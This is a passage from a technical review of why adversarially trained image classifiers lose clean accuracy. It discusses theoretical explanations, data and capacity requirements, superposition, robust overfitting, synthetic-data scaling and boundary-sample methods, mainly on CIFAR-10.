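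On CIFAR-10, a residual network reached 92.20% clean accuracy after ordinary training. Adversarial training with perturbation limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 reduced this to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57%. The theory predicts such a decline if larger limits make more features unusable, but too few training images or too little network capacity could also cause it.

The theorem assumes that robust features alone fall short of perfect accuracy ($p<1$) and that the attacker can reverse the features that would make up the difference ($\epsilon \ge 2\eta$). Nobody has measured whether either condition holds for CIFAR. People recognise most of these images and hardly notice a change of 8/255, which suggests that robust features could support very high accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using non-robust features that people ignore. They add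 that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may depend on non-robust features and lose accuracy without them.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) extends the conflict to a broader family of distributions. It studies simplified transformers that infer each task from labelled examples supplied with the query, without changing their weights. The two classes are Gaussian with opposite means and the same covariance, and the attacker's perturbations are bounded in l2 norm. Kumano proves that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy in this setting even with infinitely many training tasks and infinitely many examples per task.

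Accuracy and robustness can conflict because the best classifier for each weights the features differently. If the features are independent, with means $\mu_i$ and variances $\lambda_i$, the most accurate classifier gives feature $i$ the weight $\mu_i/\lambda_i$. The most robust one uses $\mu_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$, where $\tau$ grows with the attack limit. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.3 and variance 0.01. The most accurate classifier weights the second feature 30 times as heavily because it varies so little. That classifier has 99.9% clean accuracy, but an attack with a limit of 0.5 reduces it to 5.7%. The most robust classifier for that limit uses weights of about 0.60 and 0.44, and has 88.8% clean and 72.5% robust accuracy. If all the variances were equal, the two sets of weights would be proportional, so the same classifier would be both the most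 accurate and the most robust.

CIFAR images are not Gaussian, and no linear rule on their pixels classifies them well, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But images plausibly contain the faint, consistent patterns central to the theorem, which an attacker can overwrite with small pixel changes. Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers on two-class tasks from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Adversarial training raised their robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered their clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%.

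### When a perturbation changes the true class

Accuracy and robustness can conflict even when the data contain no noise. Zhang and colleagues, who split robust error into natural error and boundary error, give an example in which points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. The label switches every $\epsilon$ along the line, and the attacker can move a point by up to $\epsilon$. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no natural error, but every point lies within $\epsilon$ of a stretch with the other label, so the classifier's boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that assigns every point the same label has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%, the lowest possible.

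The example forces a trade-off because its classes touch. The split alone doesn't imply one, since a classifier could have zero error of both kinds. Zhang and colleagues also prove the bound on robust error that motivates TRADES, and show that no bound of this kind can be tighter for every distribution. These results justify the training objective, but they don't establish that image classes touch.

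The example also has an odd feature. When the attacker moves a point into the next stretch, the point's correct label really does change, yet robust error still counts the old label as the right answer. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the standard definition of robust error has this flaw in general and that the flaw helps cause the trade-off. Let $P(x)$ be the true label probabilities for an image $x$, and $Q(x)$ the network's. Pang and colleagues would replace the first quantity below with the second, which they call SCORE, for self-consistent robust error:

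$$\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,Q(x')\big) \qquad\qquad \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(x')\,\|\,Q(x')\big)$$

KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $x'$ ranges over the allowed perturbations of $x$.

If one image has a 90% probability of being a cat and a neighbouring image has 60%, the standard robust error is lowest with an answer of 90% on both when measured from the first image, and 60% on both when measured from the second. A network trained on it gives answers in between and gets both wrong. SCORE is lowest with 90% on the first and 60% on the second, so the true probabilities have zero error. In a one-dimensional demonstration with 60,000 examples, training on the standard robust error produced a curve that was too smooth, while training on SCORE produced one close to the true curve.

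For real images nobody knows $P(x')$, so Pang and colleagues can't minimise SCORE directly. They prove instead that if a true distance measure replaces KL, the two errors stay close:

$$|R_{\text{standard}} - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{standard}} + C$$

Here $C$ is the average, over images, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the attack limit. Reducing the standard error helps until it reaches $C$, but reducing it further makes the network smoother than the true probabilities. In the demonstration, $C$ was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise once the standard error fell below $C$.

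How much this matters for CIFAR depends on how often a change of 8/255 alters what a picture shows. For most images it seems not to, although human viewers in the small trial by Bartoldson and colleagues judged that about 10% of attacked images no longer fitted their labels. The new definition also does not change the leaderboard, because AutoAttack scores every perturbed image against the original label. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, SCORE would remove the conflict only by changing what counts as an error. After the attack, the features make the wrong label more probable, so SCORE would not penalize the classifier for choosing it, even though the attacker had changed the answer.

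### Classes that lie apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether the classes in real datasets are separated. For every CIFAR-10 training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measured in l-infinity distance. The smallest distance between differently labelled images was 0.212 within the training set and 0.220 between the test and training sets. So any two training images with different labels differ by at least 54/255 in at least one colour value, which is about seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031.

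If the classes as a whole are this far apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The proof uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. A locally Lipschitz function only has to respect such a limit near the data. Let the classes lie at least $2r$ apart, which makes $r=0.106$ here. Give every class $i$ the score

$$s_i(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest member of class } i}{r}$$

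and choose the class with the lowest score.

1. Moving an image by a distance $t$ changes its distance to any class by at most $t$, so no score changes by more than $t/r$. The scores therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$.
2. For an image of class $y$, the score $s_y$ is 0 and every other score is at least 2.
3. A perturbation smaller than $r$ leaves $s_y$ below 1 and every other score above 1, so the classifier still chooses $y$.

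At the usual attack limit of 0.031, the right class scores at most 0.29 and every other class at least 1.71. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification. They reply that the conflict in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution depends on overlapping classes and on an attack limit at least as large as the distance between the class means. The CIFAR-10 limit, by contrast, is far smaller than the measured separation between classes.

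The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it from 50,000 images. Computing its scores requires the distance from an image to the whole class. For cats, that includes every cat picture that could turn up in a test. With only 5,000 examples of each class, the rule becomes choosing the label of the nearest training image, which works badly on CIFAR-10 pixels.

The measured separation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Almost any two images made up of 3,072 values differ a lot in at least one value. A set of 60,000 random-noise images with labels assigned by coin flip would easily pass the same test, although it contains no pattern to learn.

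The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass this test. In a sample of 60,000 examples with the numbers used above, the closest pair with opposite labels would be about 3.2 apart, which is 16 times the attack limit, compared with about 7 times in CIFAR-10. Yet their theorem rules out a classifier that is both highly accurate and highly robust on new examples from that distribution. So we can't tell from this measurement whether CIFAR's classes are truly separate. Yang and colleagues accept that their result doesn't guarantee perfect performance on the whole distribution, but argue that close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test set.

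They also examined the smoothness of trained networks by searching near each CIFAR-10 test image for the largest change in output per unit of change in input. Robust accuracy in this table is accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

| Training method | Estimated Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 93.81 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on the gradient | 28.5 | 80.74 | 21.32 |
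| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.51 | 43.51 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 84.46 | 48.58 |

The robust networks are far smoother than the ordinary one. But the network trained with a gradient penalty was almost as smooth as the adversarially trained one and only half as robust. Smoothness alone doesn't protect a classifier if the scores of different classes are close together, so the proof also requires a gap of 2 between them.

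The adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images, so training finds something close to the classifier in the proof, at least for those images. On new images, robust accuracy was 50 points lower. Yang and colleagues reduced this gap with dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, but could not eliminate it.

### How many images robustness needs

A drop that large suggests a shortage of data, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already proposed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their wide residual network also fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly under attack, but on test images its robust accuracy was only 47% and its clean accuracy about 87%.

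They support this with a theorem about two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions. Each coordinate of the class mean is about 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of about $d^{1/4}$. One labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but robustness to l-infinity perturbations of up to $\epsilon$ takes about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples. If the number of examples is smaller than that by a factor of about $\log d$, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

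The $\sqrt{d}$ comes from noise left in the weights. If the learner multiplies each of $n$ examples by its label and uses the average as its weights, each weight contains a signal of about 1 and noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. On a clean test image, the noise mostly cancels across the $d$ coordinates, while the signal adds up to about $d$. An attacker who uses the sign of each weight to choose the harmful direction for each change lowers the score by roughly $\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For the signal to exceed this reduction, $n$ must be greater than about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ because $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{d}$.

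A CIFAR image has 3072 input values, and $\sqrt{3072}$ is about 55. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, and it assumes that the noise in each coordinate is independent, although neighbouring pixels are strongly related. The figure of 55 therefore suggests, at most, that robustness could require much more data.

The number of training examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of classifier. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second distribution in which every input value is +1 or −1, much like the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. A classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 erases the perturbation and needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. For this distribution, then, a change of architecture provably removes the need for extra examples. On MNIST itself, adding a rounding layer greatly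 reduced the number of images needed for robustness. CIFAR's colour values are spread over the whole range, so rounding them to two values would destroy most of the picture.

In the Gaussian model, the conflict fades with more data because the weights approach the class mean, which is best for both clean and robust accuracy. The extra examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part. Only the accuracy part requires labels, since a network can learn to keep its answers stable on unlabelled images. They prove that with enough unlabelled data, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning.

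More data doesn't always close the gap to a normally trained network, however, because that network may improve faster. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes a proof by Chen and colleagues that extra training data can widen the gap. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in experiments on MNIST. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, much as data augmentation would. As the training set grew, it helped less and eventually lowered clean accuracy.

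The assumption that training data is scarce fits CIFAR-10 fairly well. Robust networks overfit it badly, and the leading ones train on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem can explain the part of the accuracy loss that these extra images remove. Any loss that remained with unlimited images would need a different explanation, such as the non-robust features described by Tsipras and colleagues.

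### How large a network it needs

Fitting the training data smoothly also takes a large network. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke consider a network with $W$ weights and $n$ training examples of dimension $d$ whose labels contain some noise. If the network fits the labels more closely than the noise level, then, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\text{Lipschitz constant} \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{W}}$$

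Memorising $n$ labels takes only about $n$ weights, but doing it with a smooth function takes about $nd$.

The argument works by counting functions. In high dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all typical inputs, so any given smooth function is extremely unlikely to match the random part of $n$ labels. For $d$-dimensional inputs and a Lipschitz constant $L$, the probability of a match shrinks roughly as $e^{-nd/L^2}$. The number of meaningfully different functions that a network with $W$ parameters can represent grows roughly as $e^{W}$, so $W$ has to be about $nd/L^2$ or more for one of them to match the labels.

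On CIFAR, $nd$ is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million weights and WRN-70-16 has 267 million, so the square root of $nd$ divided by the number of weights is about 2.1 for the smaller network and 0.8 for the larger. These values are consistent with the success of very large networks on the robustness leaderboard, but they are only rough. The bound does not specify its constant, and it measures distance in l2, while the main leaderboard uses l-infinity. It also assumes that the inputs vary in about $d$ independent directions. Real images vary in far fewer, which would reduce the size required.

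CIFAR only partly meets the remaining premise. Networks can fit its training labels completely, but few CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, so there is little noise to memorise. With 50 million synthetic images, $nd$ is more than 500 times the number of weights in WRN-70-16, and a smooth network of that size can't fit the noise in the labels. High clean accuracy is still consistent with the law, because a network can classify new images well without memorising noise.

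### Features that share neurons

Several studies from 2025 look for a capacity limit inside individual layers. They start from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a direction in the layer's activity that stands for a property of the image, such as fur or wheels. A layer with 100 neurons can have at most 100 directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can represent more than 100 by letting their directions overlap a little.

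The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature slightly activates others. If a "wheel" feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 other features, an attacker who raises each of those by 0.1 raises "wheel" by 0.5, even in a picture with no wheel. Ordinary images rarely activate so many interfering features at once.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that superposition, the overlap between features in a network's representation, is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. Superposition would also explain the loss of clean accuracy. If a network has to reduce the overlap to become robust, it can represent fewer features and has less information to classify with.

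Gorton and Lewis's strongest evidence comes from tiny networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the number of features they stored. In one matched pair, the average interference was twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The evidence from ResNet-18 on ImageNet is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features, and found that they reconstructed this activity more accurately in robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition. They could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they couldn't test whether it causes the vulnerability there.

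*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) derived the best attack on a small linear network from the overlaps between its class directions. PGD found nearly the same attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means identical direction). When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, the directions no longer overlapped, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

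They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR with a narrow layer before the output, and tested whether overlaps between classes predicted how an attack shifted the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions for the ten classes, but 0.16 when it had 10. Clean accuracy was 58.7% with 2 dimensions and 89.3% with 10.

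The last layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has far more room than this. WRN-28-10, for example, has 640 channels for ten classes. Yet normally trained networks still fail on nearly every attacked image, so overlap between class directions is unlikely to be the main cause of their vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues point out, however, that a wide layer may use few of its dimensions. In their transformer, strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number in effective use from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. They claim only that superposition is enough to create vulnerability, and allow for other causes. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review of this research, Arora and colleagues (2026) caution that the image experiments measure overlap only at the output and do not test the attack formula on features recovered from earlier layers.

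*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against the simple version of the theory, in which robustness requires less superposition. If that version were correct, adversarial training should always reduce the number of features per neuron. They estimated this number with sparse autoencoders and found that adversarial training could either reduce or increase it. Small networks on hard tasks lost features, as the theory predicts, while large networks on easy tasks gained features and also became more robust.

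Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 cut the number of features in early layers by up to half and increased it in late layers by up to four times. In a version a quarter as wide, the late layers gained no features. So a robust network doesn't always have to give up features, and a wide one may have room to add some. The researchers tracked feature counts across these widths, so their experiment doesn't show whether the wider networks also lost less clean accuracy.

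## Experiments that change the training and keep the network fixed

Researchers have tested two explanations for the drop in clean accuracy by keeping the architecture fixed and changing the perturbation limit, the loss function, the training time or the data. If robust training forces a network to give up useful features, the drop should grow with the perturbation limit, and extra training images should not remove all of it. If the drop comes from a shortage of training images, adding more should remove most of it.

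### Stronger attacks and larger penalties

Tsipras and colleagues also measured the robust accuracy of the small CIFAR-10 network whose clean accuracy fell as they raised the l-infinity limit. For each limit, they trained a second version on batches that were half clean and half adversarial. The table lists robust accuracy under attacks with the same limit as in training.

| Limit | Clean, adversarial batches (%) | Robust, adversarial batches (%) | Clean, mixed batches (%) | Robust, mixed batches (%) |
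|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal training) | 92.20 | – | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64 | 69.92 | 90.13 | 69.10 |
| 4/255 | 86.54 | 57.79 | 88.27 | 55.60 |
| 8/255 | 79.57 | 41.93 | 84.72 | 37.56 |

With purely adversarial batches, clean accuracy falls by 2.6, 5.7 and 12.6 points, growing slightly faster than the perturbation limit. Part of the loss at 8/255 is probably due to the network's small size. Its stages have only 16 to 64 channels, while the network of Mądry and colleagues is ten times as wide and lost 7.9 points at the same limit.

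Mixing clean images into training at 8/255 recovers 5.2 points of clean accuracy and loses 4.4 points of robust accuracy, much as a lower $\beta$ does in TRADES. But robust accuracy does not always fall when clean images get more weight. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes training that draws the perturbation limit at random, with clean images as one of the options. In ResNet-18, doubling the weight of the clean option raised clean accuracy from 92.08% to 92.77% and accuracy at 8/255 by 1.4 points. In WRN-28-10, it raised clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered accuracy at 8/255 by 1.6 points.

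The effect of $\beta$ on clean accuracy also varies between experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18, raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points. When Yang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 3 and then to 6, clean accuracy went from 84.96% to 85.55% and then to 84.46%, while robust accuracy rose from 43.66% to 46.63% and then to 48.58%. All three networks classified about 99% or more of the clean training images correctly, so overfitting may have limited their clean accuracy more than $\beta$ did.

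### Training for too long

Ordinary training can usually continue until the network fits every training image without lowering its test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this doesn't hold for adversarial training. They trained networks for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after epochs 100 and 150. In what they call robust overfitting, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images peaked shortly after the first cut and then fell, although it kept rising on training images.

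| Training at 8/255 | Clean, best checkpoint (%) | Robust, best checkpoint (%) | Clean, end (%) | Robust, end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 86.1 | 56.8 | 86.6 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.1 | 55.0 | 85.0 | 49.4 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 52.7 | 28.1 | 54.1 | 21.4 |

The best checkpoint is the saved network with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. Choosing it this way uses the test images to make a training decision, but Rice and colleagues found that choosing it with 1,000 held-out training images worked nearly as well.

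Clean accuracy rose slightly in these runs while robust accuracy fell sharply, so robust overfitting can't explain the lower clean accuracy. Robust overfitting matters more when comparing methods, because stopping at a different epoch can change robust accuracy by 8 points, more than many new methods gain. Zhang and colleagues' published TRADES result came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues also stopped plain adversarial training early, it reached 57.7% robust accuracy under the same attack, compared with 56.6% for TRADES.

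Early stopping gave an 18-layer residual network 53.1% robust accuracy. Networks trained to the end with other standard remedies for overfitting, which were penalties on large weights, masking patches of each image, or blending pairs of images, reached between 44.8% and 51.2%. Of the standard remedies tested, only adding 500,000 images labelled by a normal classifier and also stopping early clearly improved on early stopping alone, reaching 59.8%.

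Yang and colleagues tested dropout, which Rice and colleagues had not. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, in this case 20% of them. With TRADES at $\beta=6$, dropout cut the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images from 42.7 to 26.5 points and raised robust test accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 84.46% to 84.69%. With plain adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy from 83.51% to 85.20% and left robust accuracy about the same.

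A normally trained network with dropout had 93.87% clean accuracy, 7 to 9 points above all the robust networks with dropout. Early stopping might have given some of the same gain in robustness, since the robust networks without dropout had trained until they fitted nearly all the clean training images.

### Does more data close the gap?

Two groups varied the size of the training set and drew opposite conclusions. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST raised clean accuracy when there were few training images and lowered it when there were many. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, although the early gain was smaller. They took this as a sign that clean accuracy and robustness would conflict no matter how much data a network had.

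Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found that the gap in clean accuracy between normal and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. They trained WRN-40-2, a narrow network, on the full CIFAR-10 training set and on random subsets as small as one fortieth of it, weighting clean and adversarial images equally. The network was too small to fit perturbations of 8/255, so they used limits of at most 2/255. On the full training set, normal training gave 94.63% clean accuracy, and adversarial training gave 94.15% at 1/255 and 92.69% at 2/255. They argue that the remaining gap could disappear with unlimited data.

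Adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when a perfect robust classifier exists, in which case the perturbed images carry correct labels. Raghunathan and colleagues show how this happens in a linear regression with three features. Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_3$ and the only training example is $(0,0,1)$, with label 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the smallest, $(0,0,1)$, which gives the first feature no weight.

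Now add the example $(1,1,0)$, whose correct label is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$, so the learner has divided the credit between a feature that matters and one that doesn't. The average squared error on new data depends on how much each feature varies:

$$\text{error before} = \lambda_1 \qquad\qquad \text{error after} = \tfrac14\lambda_1 + \tfrac14\lambda_2$$

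Here $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the variances of the first two features, which are assumed to be uncorrelated with mean zero. If $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=10$, the correct extra example raises the error from 1 to 2.75. Perturbed images could similarly raise the error of a network whose training data don't fully determine the rule it learns. With enough examples in all directions, only the true rule fits the data, so extra correct examples no longer raise the error.

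The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. They used different networks, limits and mixtures of clean and adversarial images, and the gap doesn't have to move in one direction as data grow. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove that extra data can widen the gap in simple distributions, and they work out when further data begin to shrink it. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, a related proof shows that the gap first grows and then vanishes against a weak attacker, but persists however much data is added against one strong enough to change the true label. Tsipras and colleagues may have measured the gap while it was growing, and Raghunathan and colleagues while it was shrinking.

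The predictions for unlimited data do conflict, and 50,000 images can't settle that. A better test adds images while keeping the usual limit of 8/255. Raghunathan and colleagues did this with robust self-training, a method from earlier research. A normally trained network first labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second network then trains robustly on these and the original images. The extra images need no human labels because normal training can learn the overall pattern from a few labels and supply the rest, as *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) points out for a toy problem. For linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the method never has a larger clean error than normal training, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

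Their WRN-28-10 results on CIFAR-10 used 500,000 extra images from the web. Robust accuracy is for a PGD attack at 8/255.

| Training | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Normal, extra images | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial, extra images | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| TRADES, extra images | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The fairest comparison in this table is between networks trained with the same images. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and 4.6 with them, and TRADES lowers it by 11.2 and 6.7. That supports Raghunathan and colleagues, though the extra images may not explain all of the improvement in clean accuracy. Their runs with extra images also gave half the weight to clean images, and Tsipras and colleagues gained 5.2 points of clean accuracy from such a mixture alone. But the mixture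 lowered robust accuracy in that experiment, while robust accuracy rose by 12.7 points here, so the extra images must have improved the trade-off.

At a perturbation limit of 2/255, self-training gave WRN-40-2 a clean accuracy of 95.15%, higher than the 94.63% from normal training. The normally trained network did not have the extra images used in self-training, so this comparison doesn't show that robustness at that limit comes without a loss of clean accuracy.

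### Synthetic images

A generator can produce far more images than the half million taken from the web. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time to produce new pictures that resemble its training set. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model that needs only about 20 steps per image to make training data for robust classifiers.

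Training on 50 million such images produced a WRN-70-16 with 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy, the network that Wu and colleagues compared with their vision transformers. Its robust accuracy was 4.6 points above the previous CIFAR-10 record. The improvement was 8.0 points on CIFAR-100 and, under the l2 threat model on CIFAR-10, 4.4 points, to 84.86%. These networks also beat earlier ones trained on real images from outside CIFAR. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still calls the recipe state of the art and adds a training term that aligns the classifier's internal features with those of the diffusion model.

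Zekai Wang and colleagues used no outside images, so the improvement shows that ordinary adversarial training had not used all the information in the CIFAR images. It also fits the view that most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from limited data. Their clean accuracy of 93.25% is less than 3 points below the 96.0% of a normally trained WRN-28-10. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, since a normally trained network as large as theirs, given the same synthetic images, might exceed 96.0%.

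### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much further this recipe could go with larger networks and more images. They trained eight sizes of wide residual network, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. Seven generator settings produced images of different quality. The networks saw nearly every image only once, so the results reflect the value of new images rather than repeated passes. For one version of the analysis they fitted the formula

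$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{q}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+F)^{r}$$

$L$ is the TRADES loss on attacked test data, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. $F$ is the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. The last term doesn't shrink with either, so it sets a floor on the loss. Better images, which have a lower $F$, reduce both the second term and the floor.

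The fits also indicate how to divide compute between network size and number of images. With high-quality images, the best values of both grow at similar rates, roughly as compute to the powers 0.56 and 0.43, respectively. With the lowest-quality images, the powers are 0.73 and 0.27, because adding more of these images helps less than enlarging the network. Following such rules, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the robust accuracy of Zekai Wang and colleagues' network with 20% less compute in training and 70% less per image at inference. Their largest run reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack.

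The formula predicts a plateau near 90% robust accuracy, given perfect synthetic images and unlimited compute. Reaching it would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, while the 74% network took a little over $10^{21}$. The exact ceiling deserves little confidence because it is extrapolated by a factor of nearly a billion from one family of architectures and one training method. It is safer to conclude that scaling this recipe will not bring robust accuracy close to clean accuracy with a realistic amount of compute.

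The formula constrains clean accuracy less than robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues converted TRADES loss, which combines clean and adversarial performance, into a prediction for robust accuracy only. A robust ceiling of 90% is compatible with any clean accuracy from 90% to 100%.

The ceiling is close to human performance, given the estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels. That estimate comes from a small trial in which people looked at images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best network. One picture labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse to them.

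If that estimate is right, it explains only part of the network's errors. The best network misclassifies about 26% of attacked images, and subtracting the 10% of all images that no longer fit their labels leaves 16% that are real mistakes. The 10% is also specific to the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research on larger photographs where attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily, so the figure might be lower for attacks on a less robust network.

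Such images may also make training worse. When a perturbed image of a horse no longer looks like a horse, the network is still trained to label it "horse". Pang and colleagues tried to remove this problem by redefining robust error.

### Images near the decision boundary

Perturbed images are most likely to mislead training when the original lies close to a decision boundary. Some methods, such as GAIRAT and MAIL, give these images more weight in training, while others, such as MMA and HAT, perturb them less.

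Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that adversarial training already learns the hardest images too thoroughly. They measured how far perturbations moved the logits of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In a normally trained network under random noise, the logits moved further on images it misclassified. In an adversarially trained network under a PGD attack, they moved less on images where the attack succeeded than on those where it failed. Wang and Liu conclude that the network is stable enough on these images but the decision boundary is too close to them. Their method, RPAT, encourages the logits to change in proportion to the perturbation, and they report a better trade-off than 12 earlier methods.

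A simpler explanation of the measurement is that robust networks tend to be less confident on images they misclassify. If their logits on those images are smaller, the logits can also shift less, and a small shift would be weak evidence of how well the network had learned the image.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment in *Robust Alignment*. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs at 8/255, using only the clean version of any image that the network misclassified. They defined boundary samples as correctly classified images that an attack could make the network misclassify with a perturbation limit of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. Then they changed the perturbation to either 0.8/255 or zero for one group of images at a time.

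Weakening the perturbation of boundary samples left robust accuracy almost unchanged and, at a suitable level, raised clean accuracy. Weakening it for the other images greatly reduced robustness. Yanyun Wang and colleagues suggest that perturbed boundary samples contain no pattern that carries over to new images and only complicate the decision boundary. Their full method perturbs boundary samples less and adds a consistency penalty, and they report a better trade-off than 14 related methods on three datasets.

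This would improve on lowering $\beta$, which usually raises clean accuracy but reduces robustness. However, if few training images count as boundary samples, changing their perturbations would hardly affect robustness anyway and could raise clean accuracy only slightly. No other research group appears to have repeated the experiment.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) presents a theorem about adversarial training on a mixture of normal and hard examples. As the number of hard training examples grows, clean accuracy on hard test examples rises and robust accuracy on them falls. The theorem is about the number of hard examples, while Yanyun Wang and colleagues varied how strongly to perturb them, so both results could hold. An experiment comparing the removal of boundary samples with weaker perturbation of them would help to separate the two effects.

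## Experiments that change the residual block under adversarial training

More images and better training recover part of the clean accuracy that a robust network loses. Researchers have also kept the training fixed and changed the network. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) ran the largest series of these experiments, adversarially training more than 1,200 networks for *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. At least 855 of the networks differed only in depth or width, and many of the others tested changes inside the residual block.

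They started from the usual three-stage wide residual network, in sizes from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16. Except when testing the training method itself, they used TRADES at $\beta=6$ for 100 epochs with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and averaged the results over several random seeds. They evaluated robustness with 20-step PGD (PGD-20), AutoAttack and CW-40, a 40-step attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares the logit of the correct class with the highest wrong one.

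### Rearranging the convolutions

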